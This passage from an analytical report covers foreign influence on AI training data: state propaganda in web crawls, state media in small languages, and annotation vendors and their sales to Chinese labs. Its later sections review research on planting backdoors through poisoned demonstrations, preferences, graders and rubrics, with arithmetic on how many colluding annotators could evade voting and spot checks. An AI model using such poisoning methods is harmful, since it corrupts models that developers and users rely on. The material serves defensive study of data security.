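- The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, which falsely claimed that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year.
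- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It recalled a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster, but no articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites. Common Crawl had saved the Glassbridge pages without their text, which loads separately.

A major model memorized some propaganda, and in that sense DFRLab is right to conclude that training data "has already been compromised". But the clearest case is an article that RT wrote for human readers. There is evidence that the archive contains pages from the network alleged to target models, but none yet that a model has learned from them. A newer base model of similar size, with public weights and a 2026 training cutoff, would allow a proper test.

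Chinese spam shows that unwanted foreign text can get into a developer's data without anyone planning it. Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary of tokens with software that finds common strings in a large sample of text. A long phrase gets its own token only if it appears very often. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Tianle Cai, then a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. Nearly all of them were phrases from gambling or pornography sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) later found that such phrases made up more than 23% of the vocabulary's tokens with over two Chinese characters.

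The spammers wanted customers and probably never thought about language models. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from a less carefully filtered sample of text than it used to train the model. Users found that GPT-4o often misunderstood these phrases, which suggests that they were rare in its training data. The case is therefore evidence of poor early filtering in a language that few of the company's staff could check by eye, not evidence that the spam affected the model's answers.

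### Languages with little text online

A given number of planted articles makes up a larger share of the data for a small language than for a large one. The token counts in the table come from *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The last column assumes that each article is 500 tokens long and that none are filtered out.

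| Language | Tokens in Tilde's data | Articles needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Latgalian, spoken in eastern Latvia | about 10 million | 200 |
| Maltese | 0.5 billion | 10,000 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 34,000 |
| Latvian | 9.8 billion | 196,000 |
| Russian | 77.5 billion | 1.6 million |
| English | 397 billion | 7.9 million |

At its peak rate, the Pravda network publishes enough in half a day to fill 1% of the Maltese text, and enough in nine days to fill 1% of the Latvian text. The English row covers only the portion that Tilde used. The English FineWeb corpus has more than 15 trillion tokens, and the network would need over 35 years to fill 1% of it.

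Developers can make the problem worse by trying to treat small languages fairly. To stop English from dominating, Bergmanis and colleagues repeated their Latvian text about 2.3 times during training, which would also have repeated anything planted in it. This repetition matters more for planted beliefs than for backdoors, which depend less on the poisoned text's share of the data.

State media already supply a substantial share of the training text available in some languages. Li and colleagues found that they account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Controlled outlets produced 59% of the Uyghur pages from state media, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the corpus. For Chinese, the state media share is only 0.2%, because there is so much other text. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own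 sites, which is one reason their Chinese figure is so far below the 1.64% Waight and colleagues found by matching text.

State media also supply large shares of the pages in Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), but all of those pages come from independent public broadcasters. Without them, models would have even less text in those languages to learn from. However, such languages depend on very few institutions, so a government that took control of one broadcaster would gain influence over a good part of a language's written record.

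Retrieval has the same weakness. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles, then asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. The answers varied more across languages when the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in than when they came from all the claimants. The researchers compare the first situation to a language in which one state's media dominate.

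The harm reaches fewer people because these languages have fewer users asking questions and slanted text has its strongest effects in the language it was written in. But a hostile neighbor may want to reach that small audience. Russia, for example, has more reason to care what Latvians read about NATO than what most English speakers read about it.

Tilde's developers tried to filter propaganda out of their training data. They removed websites on public blacklists, including one from Latvia's media regulator, but still found a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They then sorted their Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. That would have removed independent Russian journalists' reporting on the war along with the propaganda. Tilde could accept this loss in Russian because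 77.5 billion tokens remained. In a language with far less text, such as Maltese or Latgalian, deleting whole topics could leave a model with almost nothing to learn about them.

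## Who labels training data, and where

Annotation companies deliver their work directly to AI developers, whereas planted web pages may never reach a model. Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on these companies. Much of that money now pays for work more complex than labeling.

### From stop signs to simulated offices

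In 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the AI data industry, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president of the American data company Mercor, describes how labeling has come to require more expertise. Workers on early platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Annotators later compared chatbots' answers to produce preference data for developers. Mercor now hires mathematics olympiad medalists and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write out solutions and decide how to grade them.

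Vendors also build reinforcement learning environments, which combine a task, a system the model can act in, and an automatic grader. In one example from 硅星人, a boss messages to ask for help arranging a trip to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to work out who from old messages, check the calendar and make the bookings. The vendor builds the mailbox, calendar and booking system, resets them after every attempt, and writes the grading criteria, sometimes more than 100 for a single task. Some vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make their simulated offices realistic.

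This work is expensive. 硅星人 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete work process. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an estimate of about $300,000 for a close copy of a workplace chat program like Slack. Mercor hired 256 bankers, lawyers and consultants to build one set of simulated firms. They had an average of nearly 13 years' experience, and each spent five to ten days on the project.

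The shift to environments gives some individuals more influence over a model. An engineer who writes a faulty grader affects every attempt the model makes at that task, whereas a worker who mislabels a stop sign spoils only one picture. A deliberate flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake, because graders written in good faith are often faulty too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after a check found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed.

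Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to an industry count cited by Dagher. *Feeding the machine* reports 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale AI, the older and better-known firm. Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring tool and has grown faster than either. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's account of a financial document, as relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Smaller competitors include Turing, Handshake AI, Invisible and Micro1 in the United States and Appen in Australia.

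### Where the annotators are

Vendors rarely say how many of their workers live in each country, so the distribution is known only roughly. For simple labeling, American companies used workers in low-wage countries. Scale recruited people in Kenya, the Philippines, Venezuela and other countries through a platform called Remotasks. In January 2023, Time reported that Sama, a contractor, had paid workers in Nairobi less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

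Some labeling has moved back to rich countries because it requires expertise, since a lab that wants a model to draft American contracts needs people who know American law. Surge recruits through the platform Data Annotation Tech, which paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*. Coding tasks are easier to send abroad, because a good software engineer in Bangalore or Warsaw can write the tasks as well as one in California.

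Vendors run labeling platforms under separate names, which makes it harder to tell who is working for whom. Someone who signs up with Remotasks or Data Annotation Tech may not know that Scale or Surge runs it, let alone which lab's model the work will train. The lab knows the vendor but usually not the worker. Even a platform that checks identity documents at sign-up may not know who is using the account a month later.

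### An order resold three times

Subcontracting can hide the workers from the vendor as well. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which draws on earlier reporting by 硅星人, describes an order from a leading model developer in Beijing for 100,000 question-and-answer pairs on law, medicine and programming. The developer budgeted 50 yuan for each pair, or 5 million yuan in total (about $740,000). The order passed through three sets of middlemen.

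| Who pays | Whom they pay | Price per item |
|---|---|---|
| The developer in Beijing | A lead contractor | 50 yuan |
| The lead contractor | Subcontractors at data parks in provincial cities such as Datong, Baoding and Pingdingshan | 30 yuan |
| The subcontractors | Campus agents and organizers of part-time work | 12 to 15 yuan |
| The agents and organizers | Students at low-ranked colleges | 1.5 to 3 yuan |

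Students received 3% to 6% of what developers paid for questions that were supposed to require professional knowledge. Developers usually checked only 3% to 5% of a delivery. Contractors knew this, so they prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the other 95% with script-generated text.

A random check would have exposed this, because even 20 items picked at random would almost certainly have included some padding. The trick works only if the buyer looks only at the items on top, or if the checkers can't tell good answers from bad ones. Random checks would be much less useful against sabotage. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples among 100,000, so a random 5% sample would contain two to five of them on average.

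The case is anonymous and concerns a single order, so it does not show how common such padding is. But it is a clear example of a developer buying data without knowing who made it. The companies involved were all Chinese, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped a middleman from sending the work abroad.

According to Z Finance, large Chinese developers now train a model with and without each supplier's data, compare the results, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. The comparison is a good way to find worthless data, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

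### Drone images, a Russian platform and a breach

Labeling first became a public controversy in the United States because of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Google worked on it until staff protests led the company to let the contract expire. In February 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had sent images to Figure Eight, a company that divides work among people worldwide. The workers marked objects in the images, some for as little as a dollar an hour, and did not know they were helping a military drone program.

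Google had said that its work on Maven used unclassified data, so the arrangement probably revealed little except what kinds of objects the Pentagon wanted its software to recognize. Corrupted labels were a more serious risk because almost anyone could join the platform, though nobody has reported any tampering. Companies like Figure Eight usually protect against careless workers by giving the same image to several people and mixing in images with known answers, but a group of coordinated accounts might have outvoted the honest workers. The secrecy about what the images were for offended people, but it also provided some protection, since a saboteur who did not know their purpose had no particular reason to mislabel them.

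Toloka raised concern about its owner rather than its workers. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, launched the platform in 2014 to label data for its own products, and later sold the service to outside customers. In 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors, kept Toloka, and renamed itself Nebius. In May 2025, Jeff Bezos's investment firm led a $72 million investment in Toloka, and Nebius gave up its majority of the voting rights.

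No public evidence shows that Toloka leaked a customer's secrets or altered labels on anyone's orders. But while Yandex controlled the platform from Moscow, Russian authorities could have demanded either, and foreign customers would have had little chance of finding out. The separation changed which governments can give Toloka orders, but it didn't change the labels customers had already bought, some of which may still be in use.

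The Mercor breach in March 2026 is the only one of the three episodes in which an attacker is known to have broken in. The attackers tampered with an update to LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed the attack affected it. News accounts called the update "poisoned", meaning that it contained malicious code, not corrupted training data.

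On March 30 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes from Mercor, including source code, personal information and video interviews with experts. The group reportedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so even a small part of its training data would have cost far more to make than the asking price.

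Meta stopped working with Mercor within days and had not resumed by July. Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data. OpenAI said its users' data was not affected. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Anthropic also investigated, and a class action covered more than 40,000 people.

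The breach exposed confidential information, but Kannegieter notes that outsiders don't know whether the hackers got annotated data and labs' methods or mostly records about the experts. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have changed anything. Someone who can copy a company's files can sometimes edit them too, and the customer would have received an edited task under Mercor's name. Nobody has reported that this happened. A worried customer could compare its deliveries with copies Mercor made before the attack.

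Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the stolen data. Some may not need to, because American vendors already sell to them.

### American vendors and Chinese labs

The most widely quoted estimate of this trade comes from Forbes, which reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the number and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers labeling services in general, with no separate figure for reinforcement learning environments.

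The estimate of $500 million a year may be too high. Z Finance puts the core Chinese budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million), which would also have to cover Chinese suppliers. Both figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler work. Mercor's share of the trade, at least, seems small. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a New York Post story, says that about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China. Even 2% of its revenue for the first half of the year would be only $12 million, so Surge and the others would have to sell far more for the total to reach $500 million a year.

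In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied and that the list does not establish that all nine sold environments. The most specific finding was that Mercor had apparently sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did a lot to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. But a data supplier told 硅星人 that Moonshot rarely buys data from outside, which casts some doubt on SemiAnalysis's claim.

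Mercor has published a measure of how much its tasks can help a Chinese model. In a September 2026 guide, it described training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's first-try success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. The guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba.

Mercor is also seeking more customers in the region, including Chinese model developers, and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Appen, which bought Figure Eight shortly after the Maven story appeared, already does business with Chinese developers, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

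The vendors have said little in public. Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond when the New York Post asked for comment in August. Surge has also had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a US government contract in July. In December, after the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticized Mercor, its chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers. He put their share of revenue at less than 1% and denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which relays a Forbes report. His figure may cover a different period from the earlier 2%.

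Fenkell (2026) says in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, that the company does not train models for Chinese labs or sell them data, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell wants every data supplier that serves the American military to meet the same standard. Scale would benefit commercially from such a rule. It has sold to American national security agencies since 2020, and the rule would force several competitors to give up either their Chinese customers or their defense work.

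Chinese labs could more easily do without American vendors now than a year ago. Dagher, who wants the US government to stop the sales, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's impression from a visit in spring 2026 that China had "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. Investors have since put a lot of money into building a Chinese data industry. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a Chinese startup reached that valuation with only $30 million in orders. The padded order suggests that getting high-quality data from Chinese vendors will take longer.

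### Why leakage is the more direct concern

A vendor can help a customer's rival without stealing anything or breaking a contract. Labs test their models to find what they can't do, then order data to fill the gaps, so the vendor learns something about a lab's weaknesses and plans from each order. A vendor with several large customers gradually learns how all of them train their models. Its engineers will probably use that experience when they build environments for other customers.

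Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop using Scale after Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025, because rival labs feared that their strategies and technical methods would leak. Hovde warns that foreign investors in an American annotation company might similarly gain access to its customers' valuable data. A Chinese customer has less access than an owner would, but can still buy the kinds of training data the vendor has learned to make.

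How much a sale to a Chinese lab matters depends on whether the data is exclusive. Mahapatra says some datasets are made for a single lab, while others can be sold to several buyers by agreement. Dagher says exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as nonexclusive ones. A Chinese lab that buys a nonexclusive dataset gets nothing that an American lab had paid to keep private, although it may still catch up faster. The more serious accusation is that vendors adapt exclusive work for Chinese customers, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether they do. Two US House committees have recommended that Congress look into the sales.

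Poisoning would require additional steps. A Chinese lab that buys from Mercor receives data but has no obvious opportunity to insert any into an American lab's order. It would have to recruit someone on the staff or persuade the vendor to betray its main customers for 1% or 2% of its revenue. China's intelligence law doesn't give Beijing authority over an American company in San Francisco, but if a vendor opened an office in China, the government could give orders to the local staff. Leaked material might also help a poisoner, since someone who has read a lab's grading criteria knows which mistakes its graders will miss.

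Of all the customers, Chinese labs have the most direct reason to fear poisoning, because they buy tasks and graders from companies that are subject to American law, some of which also work for the Pentagon. Nobody has reported an American vendor carrying out the kind of covert poisoning that Major Conti, the US Army lawyer, recommended. But Chinese labs have to trust their American suppliers, much as Toloka's foreign customers had to trust Yandex.

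## What a dishonest annotator could achieve

How much damage a dishonest annotator could do depends mostly on what they produce, because demonstrations, preference labels and graders affect a model in different ways.

### From one judgment to a model

Demonstrations are the most direct route, because the developer trains the model to predict the annotator's answer word by word.

Preferences work less directly. The developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the annotators' choices. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that

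P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

fits the annotators' choices as well as possible. The main model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior. No annotator sees these new answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model on the choices themselves.

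The formula suggests why scattered wrong labels do little harm. If annotators pick the worse answer in a share *q* of similar comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). When *q* is 5%, the gap is 2.9, and the reward model still gives the better answer a 95% chance of being preferred. The worse answer scores higher only when *q* exceeds one half.

As with web text, a rare trigger gets around this, because attackers can supply nearly all the labels for triggered examples but only a tiny share of the whole dataset. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, since real reward models generalize from one kind of example to another, but it agrees with an early experiment. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data could plant a backdoor through DPO, whereas attacks without a trigger needed about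 25%.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, taught models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and spread 100 poisoned examples across five of them. They tested the models on 13 other tasks, using negative texts with Bond's name inserted.

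The 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive when the poisoned examples had false labels, and 55.6% when the labels were correct and only the choice of examples was malicious. The second result is more troubling for a company that checks its annotators, because a supervisor who reviewed those labels would find nothing wrong.

Wan and colleagues also tried a defense. They removed the 6.3% of training examples that the model predicted worst, which eliminated half the poison. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. They had ranked the examples after two passes through the data. If they had waited until after six passes, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the examples to remove the same amount of poison.

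Later studies have moved from classifiers to chatbots, as in the GPT-3.5 backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 50 to 90 examples. Because models are usually trained further after learning from demonstrations, researchers have also tested how later training affects a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero, whether the team used DPO or a reward model.

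### Poisoned preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the best-known early study of poisoned preference data. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

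Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 43%. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning. Guessing would give 50%, so even with the trigger the model picked the harmful answer only slightly more often than chance. With 5% of the data poisoned, its accuracy with the trigger fell to 28%.

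The final chatbot was much harder to corrupt. It became reliably harmful only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic or the reinforcement learning ran twice as long. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suspected that this kind of training tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. But they also made two assumptions that help the attacker: that nobody checked the labels, and that the developer would reuse the attacker's requests during reinforcement learning.

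DPO is generally easier to poison, but models vary widely in how vulnerable they are. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first test poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. On average, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The second test poisoned 5% of the pairs to try to damage one quality at a time. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12.

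The formula that Fu and colleagues fitted suggests that a minimal amount of poison would not change a model's behavior substantially, although they conclude that it can. The logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the poisoned share, so the rate itself climbs slowly at first and steeply later. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the fitted line implies that 0.1% poison would raise mentions by less than half, from a rate close to zero.

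In another experiment relevant to dormant backdoors, they trained two models to be less helpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. The models were also less helpful when the prompt gave 2026 or 2027, years absent from the training data.

### Two stages, and ordinary users

Sanderson and colleagues argue that testing one kind of data at a time makes post-training look safer than it is. In their experiments, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data did almost nothing by itself. When they also poisoned 2% of the refusal demonstrations, the combination produced a working backdoor in every model except the smallest. Rando and Tramèr had also put their poisoned examples in the demonstrations, which may partly explain why they succeeded at 5%, although they report that the attack also works without poisoned demonstrations.

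With DPO, poisoning 2% of the preferences was enough alone. An attacker who also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals needed only 1%.

The two sets of poisoned data need to share a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, neither had much effect on a model trained with a reward model. Saboteurs working separately at two vendors would therefore help each other little, but a government with authority over both vendors could give them the same trigger. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages suppressed the first backdoor, so buying data for an intermediate round from an independent supplier might offer some protection.

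An attacker may not need a job as an annotator, because some developers also train on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. When the model had to choose between two statements about an invented animal, it picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. But on an open-ended question, the model went back to its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood.

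Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers after just 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, an attacker could use user ratings more effectively for sabotage than for propaganda.

### Faulty graders

Training that uses an automatic grader for its reward has no preference labels to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially robust to preference poisoning, but people still write the tasks and the graders.

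Most of the relevant experiments involve graders that are wrong by accident or that researchers broke on purpose. Earlier studies mostly looked at random mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that graders that consistently misjudge answers with a certain property can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. A grader's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which a language model's reward rose while its answers became less correct.

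*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven deliberately faulty graders, each with a flaw at one stage, and used an exact grader to track the true score. One flaw led the model to pad its answers, but an overall performance measure did not show the padding. A developer who buys a task usually has no exact grader for comparison, since a developer who had one would not need the vendor's grader.

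Poisoned tasks can plant a backdoor in a model even when the grader is honest. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted one in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters without changing the grader, using about 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2% of the training set. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

When no program can check a model's answers, developers often use another model to judge them against written scoring criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes edits to a rubric that shift a judge's preferences while the judge still passes its benchmark tests. A model trained on the judge's choices then picks up the same bias. An attacker can also poison the judge's own training data. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of that data tripled the score the judge gave the attacker's model.

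A grader written as code is easier to check than a person's opinion, because the developer can run it repeatedly before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching systematically for wrong answers that a grader accepts. This should catch many careless errors, but it could miss a deliberate flaw that only a secret trigger activates.

### How many workers it would take

Suppose 500 workers produce 100,000 comparisons, or 200 each, and only one worker judges each comparison. Three colluding workers could then corrupt 0.5% of the dataset, the share that compromised Rando and Tramèr's reward model. Corrupting 5%, the share that compromised their final chatbot, would take 25 workers.

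These numbers apply only if the colluders corrupt every comparison they label, and a few test questions with known answers would expose workers who did that. If they corrupted only one comparison in ten, it would take 25 workers to corrupt 0.5% of all comparisons and 250, half the workforce, to corrupt 5%.

The sums are also based on the share of ratings that are poisoned, but Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more. By number, Rando and Tramèr's 212 conversations are about one worker's entire output here, and their 2,100 are the output of 11 workers.

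Majority voting changes these numbers. Suppose three randomly chosen workers judge each comparison, so that everyone now judges 600. If a share *p* of the workers are colluding and honest workers never make mistakes, the colluders win a comparison only when they hold at least two of the three votes:

P(corrupted) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For small *p* this is roughly 3*p*², so a conspiracy one tenth the size corrupts only about a hundredth as many comparisons.

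But honest workers make mistakes, and a lone colluder wins whenever at least one of the two honest workers is wrong. If each honest worker picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, this happens in 36% of cases (1 − 0.8²). The table shows how many colluders it would take if they always voted for the wrong answer.

| Share of comparisons corrupted | One worker each | Three workers, honest ones never wrong | Three workers, honest ones wrong 20% of the time |
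|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| 2% | 10 | 43 | 10 |
| 5% | 25 | 69 | 23 |

If honest workers err 20% of the time, voting gives almost no protection, because each colluder sees three times as many comparisons and gets the label they want on slightly more than a third of them. The 20% is an assumption, and honest workers would rarely be wrong about something as obvious as whether a refusal is safer than detailed help with a crime. Voting therefore protects well against blatant corruption but poorly against slanted judgments on difficult questions.

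The developer could keep only unanimous comparisons, which would cut a lone colluder's success rate to 4% but also throw away 48% of the comparisons that three honest workers had judged. No voting rule would catch poison like Wan and colleagues' correctly labeled examples, because honest workers would agree with the labels.

Dividing the work differently may help more. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each request and ranked the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that the person who could insert a trigger would not choose the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an annotator who can change only the label as the most realistic attacker. Such a worker would have to rely on a trigger that already occurs in other people's requests, such as a political topic.

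None of these measures works if the vendor itself is compromised. The vendor assigns the comparisons, counts the votes and sends the customer a file of results, so one manager could change 5,000 labels in that file after 500 honest workers had finished.

The customer could ask another firm to relabel a sample, but honest mistakes would make tampering hard to detect. If workers at both firms are wrong 20% of the time, the firms will disagree on about 320 of every 1,000 comparisons. Changing 5% of the labels would add about 24 disagreements, and changing 0.5% would add two or three. Chance typically changes the total by about 15 in either direction, so the customer would need a much larger sample or clearer questions.

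### Compared with the open web

Graf and colleagues estimate that a web commenter would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a corpus. An annotator needs far fewer attempts, because a few hundred bad labels go almost directly into one of the last stages of training.

The annotator is also much easier to identify than a web commenter, who can be anonymous, because the annotator has an account and gets paid. The vendor, in turn, could lose its contract. A developer that finds a bad label can ask who made it and check the rest of that person's work. These advantages shrink when middlemen resell the work or the vendor's own government orders the mislabeling.

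As of early December 2026, no public case shows a state directing annotators to corrupt training data. Hershkovitz lists annotators, labeling vendors and agents planted in foreign laboratories as possible routes, but the source cited for the planted agents is Major Conti's proposal, not a real case. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preferences in image generation, calls an attacker's access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

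The experiments on demonstrations and preferences share that premise, because the researchers altered the data themselves. They did not try to get bad labels past a working vendor's quality checks, so it is unknown how often those checks would have stopped the labels.

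## Training on text written by foreign models

Developers increasingly use models to do annotators' work. Chinese companies make many of the best models that anyone can download, so American and European developers often train on text that a Chinese model wrote. That text can carry habits that the Chinese company trained into its model, even if everyone who handles the text afterward is honest.

### How one model trains another

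Researchers call the model that produces the data the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student." A teacher can write answers to prompts, rewrite existing documents, or grade the student's work.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the American chip company NVIDIA, describes a typical use of synthetic data. The team took questions from the training portions of public datasets, had a model write similar questions with answers, and removed malformed and duplicate items. Adding this material to a training run of 100 billion tokens raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science, from 30.8 to 41.9. Its scores on code, common sense and general knowledge rose by less than 2 points each. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the test format, but gains like these are why developers want synthetic data.

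A student can also learn from a teacher that writes nothing. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In "on-policy" distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each position. Training then shrinks the gap between the two, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, define as

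gap = Σ *p*_S(*v*) × ln(*p*_S(*v*) / *p*_T(*v*))

Here *p*_S and *p*_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The gap is zero when their probabilities match for every token. Inspecting the training text would reveal little about the teacher, because the student wrote all of it.

### Which teachers developers use

The Olmo team took nearly 2% of the data for one training stage from an Alibaba model. NVIDIA has relied on Chinese models much more heavily. According to its published counts, Alibaba's Qwen models wrote about 94% of the roughly 30 million examples in its Llama-Nemotron dataset, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote another 4%. Meta's Llama, NVIDIA's own models and Mixtral, a French model, wrote the rest.

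Nearly all of these examples are math problems or code. Only 39,792 are ordinary chat and 31,426 concern safety. The safety figure matches the number of examples that Mixtral wrote, so NVIDIA probably did not use a Chinese model for those examples. A later report, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), describes using Chinese models to write conversational data too. DeepSeek's R1 answered the math, science and coding prompts, while a large Qwen model answered prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations, including about 550,000 from one collection.

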